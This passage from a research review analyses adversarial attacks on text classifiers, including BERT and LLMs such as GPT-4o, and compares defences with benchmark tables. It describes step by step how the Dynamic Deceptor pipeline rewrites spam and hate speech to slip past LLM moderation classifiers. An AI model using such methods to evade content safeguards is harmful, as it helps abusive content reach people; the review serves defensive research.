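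They then added the translator to the attack. Whenever the attack tries a substitute, it translates the new text into the chosen languages and back, classifies the results, and discards any that no longer get the wrong label. The rest must still meet the usual limits on similarity and grammar. The method works with any attack that ranks words and replaces them one by one. The attacker needs only a translation program, which anyone can download.

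The table gives the number of successful attacks as a percentage of the original attack's successes without translation, then the share of words changed in the original and new versions.

| Attack | MR, success | MR, words changed | Yelp, success | Yelp, words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 70.7% | 16.1% → 19.3% | 60.0% | 41.4% → 56.3% |
| TextBugger | 74.7% | 5.2% → 11.8% | 71.4% | 34.6% → 34.6% |
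| PWWS | 69.4% | 11.6% → 15.2% | 68.8% | 35.9% → 50.9% |

So the attacker loses about 30% of the successes, and the rest still work after translation. Bhandari and Chen allowed 40 substitutes per word and found that a higher limit produced more texts that survived translation.

According to the printed algorithm, the attack outputs the translated text, not the translator's input. If so, the guarantee is weaker than the paper suggests, because a defender would translate the text again and might get different wording. This would also help explain the higher share of changed words, since translation changes words too.

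These results weaken the argument that adversarial texts that survive rewriting are too rare for an attacker to find, since there are plenty for translation at least. If the 70.7% for TextFooler on MR held in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, where the ordinary attack succeeded 80.4% of the time, the new attack would succeed about 57% of the time. BERT with back-translation would then have a robust accuracy of roughly 86.2% × (1 − 0.57) ≈ 37%. This estimate is rough because the two groups set different limits on their attacks.

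Choosing the intermediate language at random would give only limited protection. Bhandari and Chen prepared TextFooler texts against two of three languages (Spanish, German and French) and tested them on the third. Between 67% and 74% still worked, compared with about 51% of ordinary TextFooler texts. But these languages are fairly close to English and to one another, so translating through Chinese, as TextShelter does, might remove more of the attacker's changes.

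Nobody seems to have tried the same filter on random synonyms. The attacker would rewrite each candidate, say, 20 times and keep it only if at least 15 of the rewrites fooled the classifier. The averaging attack by Wang and colleagues is similar, but it uses the average score to guide the search and doesn't require most rewrites of the final text to fool the classifier.

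## Comparisons with other defences, and large language models as classifiers

Most defences have been tested mainly by the people who designed them. Other groups have also tested SAFER, which classifies a text by taking a vote over copies with random synonym substitutions, but their results vary widely. The most recent results are from Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*. The table gives BERT's percentage accuracy under TextFooler, first without SAFER and then with it.

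| Who ran the test | SST-2 | MR | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | 39.8 → 75.6 | 16.9 → 55.4 | 12.4 → 88.1 | – |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | – | – | 10.3 → 39.5 | 19.1 → 31.8 |
| Zeng and colleagues, summed scores | – | – | – | 5.6 → 26.1 |
| Zeng and colleagues, majority vote | – | – | – | 5.6 → 78.6 |
| Wang, Xiao and colleagues | 6.3 → 7.6 | 5.4 → 10.8 | – | – |

On SST-2, SAFER adds 36 points in one test and about one point in another.

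Synonym lists account for some of this. In their 2021 benchmark, Li, Xu and colleagues gave the attacker and the defender different lists, because a real defender can't choose the attacker's words. When they let SAFER use the attacker's list, its accuracy on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6%. Two other defences that train on synonyms gained 11 and 16 points from the same change.

The way SAFER reports its vote matters even more. With a majority vote instead of summed scores, it reached 78.6% in this benchmark too. Papers also differ in their query limits and similarity thresholds. The number of test texts matters less, because at an accuracy near 50% the standard error is 3.5 points with 200 texts and 1.6 points with 1,000, far too small to explain the gaps in the table.

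### The 2021 benchmark

Li, Xu and colleagues compared eleven defences under the same limits, with BERT as the classifier. These were live-attack tests, in which the attacks queried the defended system, and they used 1,000 texts from each dataset. Voting defences had to sum their scores over 100 copies of each text for AG News and 16 for IMDB. The benchmark included SAFER and RanMASK, which hides random words, but no anomaly detectors.

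The table shows the main results, in percent.

| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Training on attacked texts | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
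| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

The overall winner, FreeLB++, neither detects nor randomizes anything. It is a form of adversarial training that shifts the word embeddings instead of replacing words. For each training text, it looks for a shift δ that makes the classifier's error larger, then trains the classifier to give the right label anyway. It builds the shift in steps of length α, each following the gradient g of the error:

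δ_{t+1} = δ_t + α g / ‖g‖

If the shift starts at zero, its length after t steps is therefore at most tα. The original method, FreeLB, also shortened any shift that exceeded a small limit, typically 0.01. Removing that limit raised accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 30.5% to 45.8% and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. FreeLB++ does this and takes 30 steps on AG News, which gave the best robust accuracy.

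FreeLB++ also runs the classifier only once per text, while the voting defences run it 16 or 100 times. However, the ranking depends on the rule about summed scores. SAFER would have come well ahead on AG News with a majority vote, but Li, Xu and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because a majority vote keeps attackers from seeing their progress.

### The 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, extended the comparison to six datasets and newer defences. Besides the film reviews of SST-2 and MR, they used MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same), SciTail (whether one sentence follows from another) and two sets of commonsense questions. They ran TextFooler and TextBugger on entire test sets, again attacking the defended classifiers directly. All eight defences change how the classifier is trained, so the benchmark does not test detectors or random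 rewriting, but it does show how well competing defences perform.

Each pair in the table gives BERT's clean accuracy and its accuracy under TextFooler, in percent.

| Defence | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 / 6.6 | 85.6 / 3.9 | 84.4 / 2.3 | 92.8 / 44.5 |
| FreeLB | 92.0 / 8.6 | 86.3 / 6.7 | 85.5 / 11.5 | 93.6 / 47.0 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.2 / 15.5 | 85.8 / 11.1 | 83.0 / 6.0 | 92.6 / 50.8 |
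| TTSO | 91.7 / 41.6 | 86.0 / 35.3 | 83.8 / 41.6 | 92.3 / 52.0 |
| TTSO++ | 91.8 / 43.3 | 86.0 / 38.1 | 83.5 / 42.5 | 93.7 / 54.5 |

Label smoothing trains the classifier to be slightly less than certain. TTSO divides the classifier's raw scores by a "temperature" of 10 during training, before converting them into probabilities. TTSO++, Wang and Lin's own variant, sets the temperature for each text to

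T = 10 + 0.5 × H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a measure of the classifier's uncertainty. With two labels, H(p) is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so T only varies between 10 and about 10.35. It's therefore no surprise that TTSO++ performs much like TTSO.

The large gains from both methods may come partly from hiding the scores, as a majority vote does. To reach 95% confidence at a temperature of 10, the correct label's raw score must lead by about 29. If the temperature goes back to 1 after training, a lead of 29 gives a confidence so close to 100% that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to 100%. Deleting an important word might cut the lead to 20, but the confidence would still round to 100%, so TextFooler could not rank the words.

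Wang and Lin call this problem an "illusion of robustness" and argue that TTSO counteracts it by correcting the classifier's confidence. But they report no test in which the attacker rescales the scores or uses only the labels, so it isn't clear how much of the gain would remain against such attacks.

FreeLB did much worse here than FreeLB++ did in 2021. However, Wang and Lin gave FreeLB five steps instead of 30 and didn't use the 2021 limits on the attacks, so this doesn't show that FreeLB++ would fail too. Larger classifiers didn't solve the problem either. An undefended BGE-M3, with 567 million parameters, had 6.6% accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler, the same as BERT.

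### Masking the rarest words

Newer defences still combine detection with changes to the input. In *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) mask suspicious words and classify the remaining text.

1. During training, it inserts mask markers at the start of each text, equal in number to 20% of the text's length. The classifier learns to cope with masks while still seeing every word.
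2. When a new text arrives, it masks the 20% of words that are rarest in the training data, then classifies the text once.

The training step and the masking step work much better together than alone. On SST-2 under TextFooler, accuracy was 4.6% with neither, 30.4% with only the training step, 41.7% with only the masking step and 63.3% with both. Filling the gaps with a language model's guesses lowered the combined accuracy to 52.9%, presumably because some of the guesses changed the meaning.

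In the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered, the method masked about 43 words per review, 69% of which were unaltered. It still labelled 76.3% of the reviews correctly, because long reviews contain enough other words to classify them. On the short reviews of MR, it found only 63% of the altered words, and accuracy was 55.2%. A detector based on a masked language model found 76% of the altered words and raised accuracy to 65.3%.

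Yang and colleagues report higher average accuracy for their method on SST-2, AG News, MR and IMDB than for all the rival defences they list. But they copied most of the rival scores from other papers. For example, their figures for FreeLB++ and undefended BERT on AG News and IMDB match those of Li, Xu and colleagues to the decimal wherever the attacks overlap, and Li, Xu and colleagues used live attacks. Yang and colleagues appear to have tested their own method on stored texts, which is usually an easier test, since they describe selecting 1,000 texts that an attack had already altered successfully.

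They reran only one other defence themselves, MI4D, an earlier method that inserts masks at random and leaves the suspicious words in place. The table shows the accuracies of both methods in percent, with MI4D first in each pair.

| Dataset | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.0 / 91.9 | 44.1 / 63.3 | 42.7 / 70.3 | 54.7 / 71.3 |
| AG News | 93.0 / 92.8 | 67.3 / 82.3 | 70.1 / 83.6 | 66.7 / 85.8 |
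| IMDB | 91.8 / 91.9 | 56.6 / 76.3 | 63.5 / 79.6 | 89.9 / 84.2 |
| MR | 85.8 / 86.0 | 45.7 / 55.2 | 50.8 / 62.6 | 59.5 / 68.7 |

Removing the suspicious words clearly helps in all but one of these tests, and adding some randomness helps a little more. In one variant, each suspicious word has a 60% chance of being masked, a 30% chance of having a mask inserted before it and a 10% chance of being left alone. This variant raised average accuracy from 69.1% to 71.4% on SST-2 and from 80.5% to 82.3% on IMDB.

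A live attacker could probably do much better against the standard version, which gives steady scores. Mozes and colleagues' frequency method, which uses the same clue, lost most of its benefit under live attack.

### Removing a dominant direction

Wang, Xiao and colleagues took a different approach with PURE, which changes the classifier's internal vectors. BERT produces one vector for each token in a text, and these vectors tend to share a strong common direction. PURE finds that direction, v₁, separately for each text and subtracts it. If the rows of the matrix X are the token vectors, then

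X ← X − (X v₁) v₁ᵀ

Suppose a text has two tokens with the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their dominant direction is (1, 0). PURE removes the component along this direction, which the tokens share, and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which preserve the difference between them. The classifier is trained with this step in place and needs no attacked texts for training.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues hypothesize that attacks exploit a few dominant directions, so spreading the information more evenly should leave fewer weak spots. Their tests were demanding, with live attacks on entire test sets. They ran the same tests on two randomized defences, SAFER and AdvFooler, the latter of which adds noise to the internal vectors. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

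| Defence | SST-2, clean | SST-2, TextFooler | SST-2, PWWS | MR, clean | MR, TextFooler | MR, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 6.3 | 13.8 | 85.6 | 5.4 | 13.2 |
| SAFER | 91.8 | 7.6 | 14.1 | 86.3 | 10.8 | 17.4 |
| AdvFooler | 90.6 | 11.6 | 17.4 | 83.3 | 14.9 | 20.9 |
| PURE | 90.9 | 30.4 | 36.0 | 85.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Both randomized defences did poorly. PURE did much better, but most attacks on it still succeeded. TTSO++ reached 43.3% on SST-2 in a very similar test, although the doubt about hidden scores applies to that figure.

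PURE was also less effective on Qwen2.5, a newer kind of model that generates text. On SST-2 under TextFooler, it raised accuracy only from 5.7% to 9.1%. Removing the three strongest directions raised accuracy under attack to 13.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.2%. Wang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that in such models the attacker's changes spread over several directions.

DiffuseDef (2025) also repairs internal vectors. It adds a diffusion layer that learns to predict random noise, and applies this layer repeatedly to remove the attacker's disturbance from the vectors before classification. Dang and Ma's method similarly moves suspicious embeddings back to where normal ones lie.

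### Do the same edits fool large language models?

A large language model can classify a text when prompted to. Wang and Lin left such models out of their benchmark, partly because the ones they tried were less accurate than BERT on clean texts. Llama-3-8B, for instance, scored 89.5% on SST-2 and 76.9% on MRPC, compared with BERT's 91.5% and 84.4%. That reason is weaker now, since these were small models from 2024.

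Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on 100 altered texts per dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without and then with their masking defence.

| Model and dataset | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 75.1 → 82.3 | 80.9 → 87.5 | 86.1 → 90.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, MR | 71.7 → 81.1 | 83.9 → 90.2 | 79.9 → 87.4 |
| GPT-3.5, SST-2 | 78.4 → 84.4 | 82.1 → 88.1 | 89.1 → 91.2 |
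| GPT-3.5, AG News | 70.9 → 89.9 | 70.3 → 87.8 | 74.7 → 90.3 |

TextFooler's edits lower Llama-3-8B's accuracy by about 14 points on SST-2 and 12 on MR, compared with the clean accuracies Wang and Lin report. This is a rough estimate, because the two groups used different prompts. The same attack lowers BERT's accuracy by more than 80 points, but Yang and colleagues don't say which classifier their attacks were aimed at. If it was BERT, some of the language models' advantage is due to attacks usually working less well on models they weren't aimed at.

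In this test, the language model itself picked out the suspicious words, and the defence masked them before the model classified the text. The prompt drew on 1,000 training texts with masks inserted. If the models without the defence didn't get the same examples, the examples could account for some of the improvement.

Larger models resist small edits even better. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political statements. One of their attacks, PromptAttack, uses a language model to add typing errors, swap in synonyms or paraphrase the text, without guidance about what might work, and it almost never succeeded. This fits the *JevAdvBench* results for Jev, a more recent model.

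### Rewrites with a purpose

Sultana and colleagues then built a stronger attack, Dynamic Deceptor, which needs only the classifier's label. It works as follows.

1. A language model explains why the classifier probably chose its label.
2. A second model turns the explanation into instructions for changing the text.
3. A third model rewrites the text accordingly.
4. A fourth checks that the new version still means roughly the same.
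5. If the rewrite fails to fool the classifier or changes the meaning too much, the attack uses that feedback to try again, for up to eight rounds.

On GPT-4o, this costs about seven cents per text. The table gives the success rates of both attacks, in percent, on harmful texts that the classifier originally labelled correctly.

| Texts | GPT-4o, PromptAttack | GPT-4o, Dynamic Deceptor | Llama-3-70B, PromptAttack | Llama-3-70B, Dynamic Deceptor |
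|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 1.0 | 51.5 | 0.0 | 63.5 |
| Other spam | 0.0 | 47.4 | 0.0 | 61.3 |
| Hate speech | 0.0 | 96.8 | 1.1 | 98.9 |
| Toxic comments | 0.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 86.0 |
| False political statements | 1.2 | 65.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The attacker doesn't need to use the same model as the classifier. When GPT-4o wrote the attacks on Llama-3-70B, between 48% and 93% succeeded.

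These rates probably overstate the problem. A language model checked whether the meaning had survived, and when Sultana and colleagues read the results, they found that these checks were sometimes too lenient. Rewritten hate speech was often less aggressive, so a classifier may be right to stop labelling it hateful. Some false statements gained invented details. Spam lost its links and phone numbers, and although a spammer could put the links back, that might make the message easier to catch.

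### Three defences against the rewrites

Sultana and colleagues tested three defences on a fixed set of texts that had already succeeded as attacks. The texts came from Dynamic Deceptor and from a cheaper version that uses fixed instructions.

The first detector flags texts to which a language model assigns a low probability. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal texts, it missed between 77% and 100% of the attacks. A version that examines the text in short stretches missed at least 97%. Rewrites by a language model are fluent, so they contain little that such a detector would flag.

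The second method prompts a language model to judge whether a text looks like an attack. It missed at least 92% of attacks and wrongly flagged up to 32% of normal texts. But it caught every example of a much cruder attack that inserts instructions to the classifier, so the approach works when the tampering is obvious.

The third defence paraphrases the text before classifying it, much as back-translation does. It restored the correct label for 14% to 40% of the spam, though the 40% is only 10 of 25 texts, and for at most 3.5% of the hate speech. Language models tend to tone down hateful language when they paraphrase it, so the defence, like the attack, made the texts less likely to be classified as hate speech.

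This is a problem for *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, which proposes having a language model write several rewrites of each post. Several detectors classify the post and its rewrites, and the system averages their predictions, giving more weight to those it estimates to be more reliable. The argument is that an altered post and its rewrites keep the original meaning, so a generally accurate detector should classify most of them correctly, and more rewrites should make the average more reliable. That depends on the rewrites staying harmful. If most of them are milder than the original, adding more makes a wrong answer more likely.

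### Defending a classifier behind an interface

Many companies reach their language model through an interface that only accepts and returns text. They can't use defences that need the model's internal vectors, and they often can't use those that need retraining, but they can still use defences that work on the text alone.

| What the defence needs from the classifier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Only a label | A separate anomaly detector, random synonyms, back-translation, masking, majority votes |
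| A confidence score for each label | Word-level differential reaction, RTD-Guard, the frequency method, summed votes |
| Internal vectors or gradients | Robust density estimation, the residue detector, GPS, AdvFooler, PURE, DiffuseDef |
| Control over training | Adversarial training, FreeLB++, TTSO |

Some defences in the second group could be adapted. A detector that masks words and measures the drop in confidence could instead check whether the label changes, though it would miss drops too small to change the label. The defender could also prompt the model for a confidence score, but that score may not reflect the model's real uncertainty.

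Masking is easier to use with a large language model than with BERT. A BERT classifier that has never seen masks in training can lose a lot of accuracy when they appear, whereas a defender can tell a large language model in the prompt that some words are missing. Voting methods such as CluCERT also work through an interface, but every copy incurs a fee, so a defender with heavy traffic has a strong reason to run a cheap detector first and make the extra requests only for the texts it flags.
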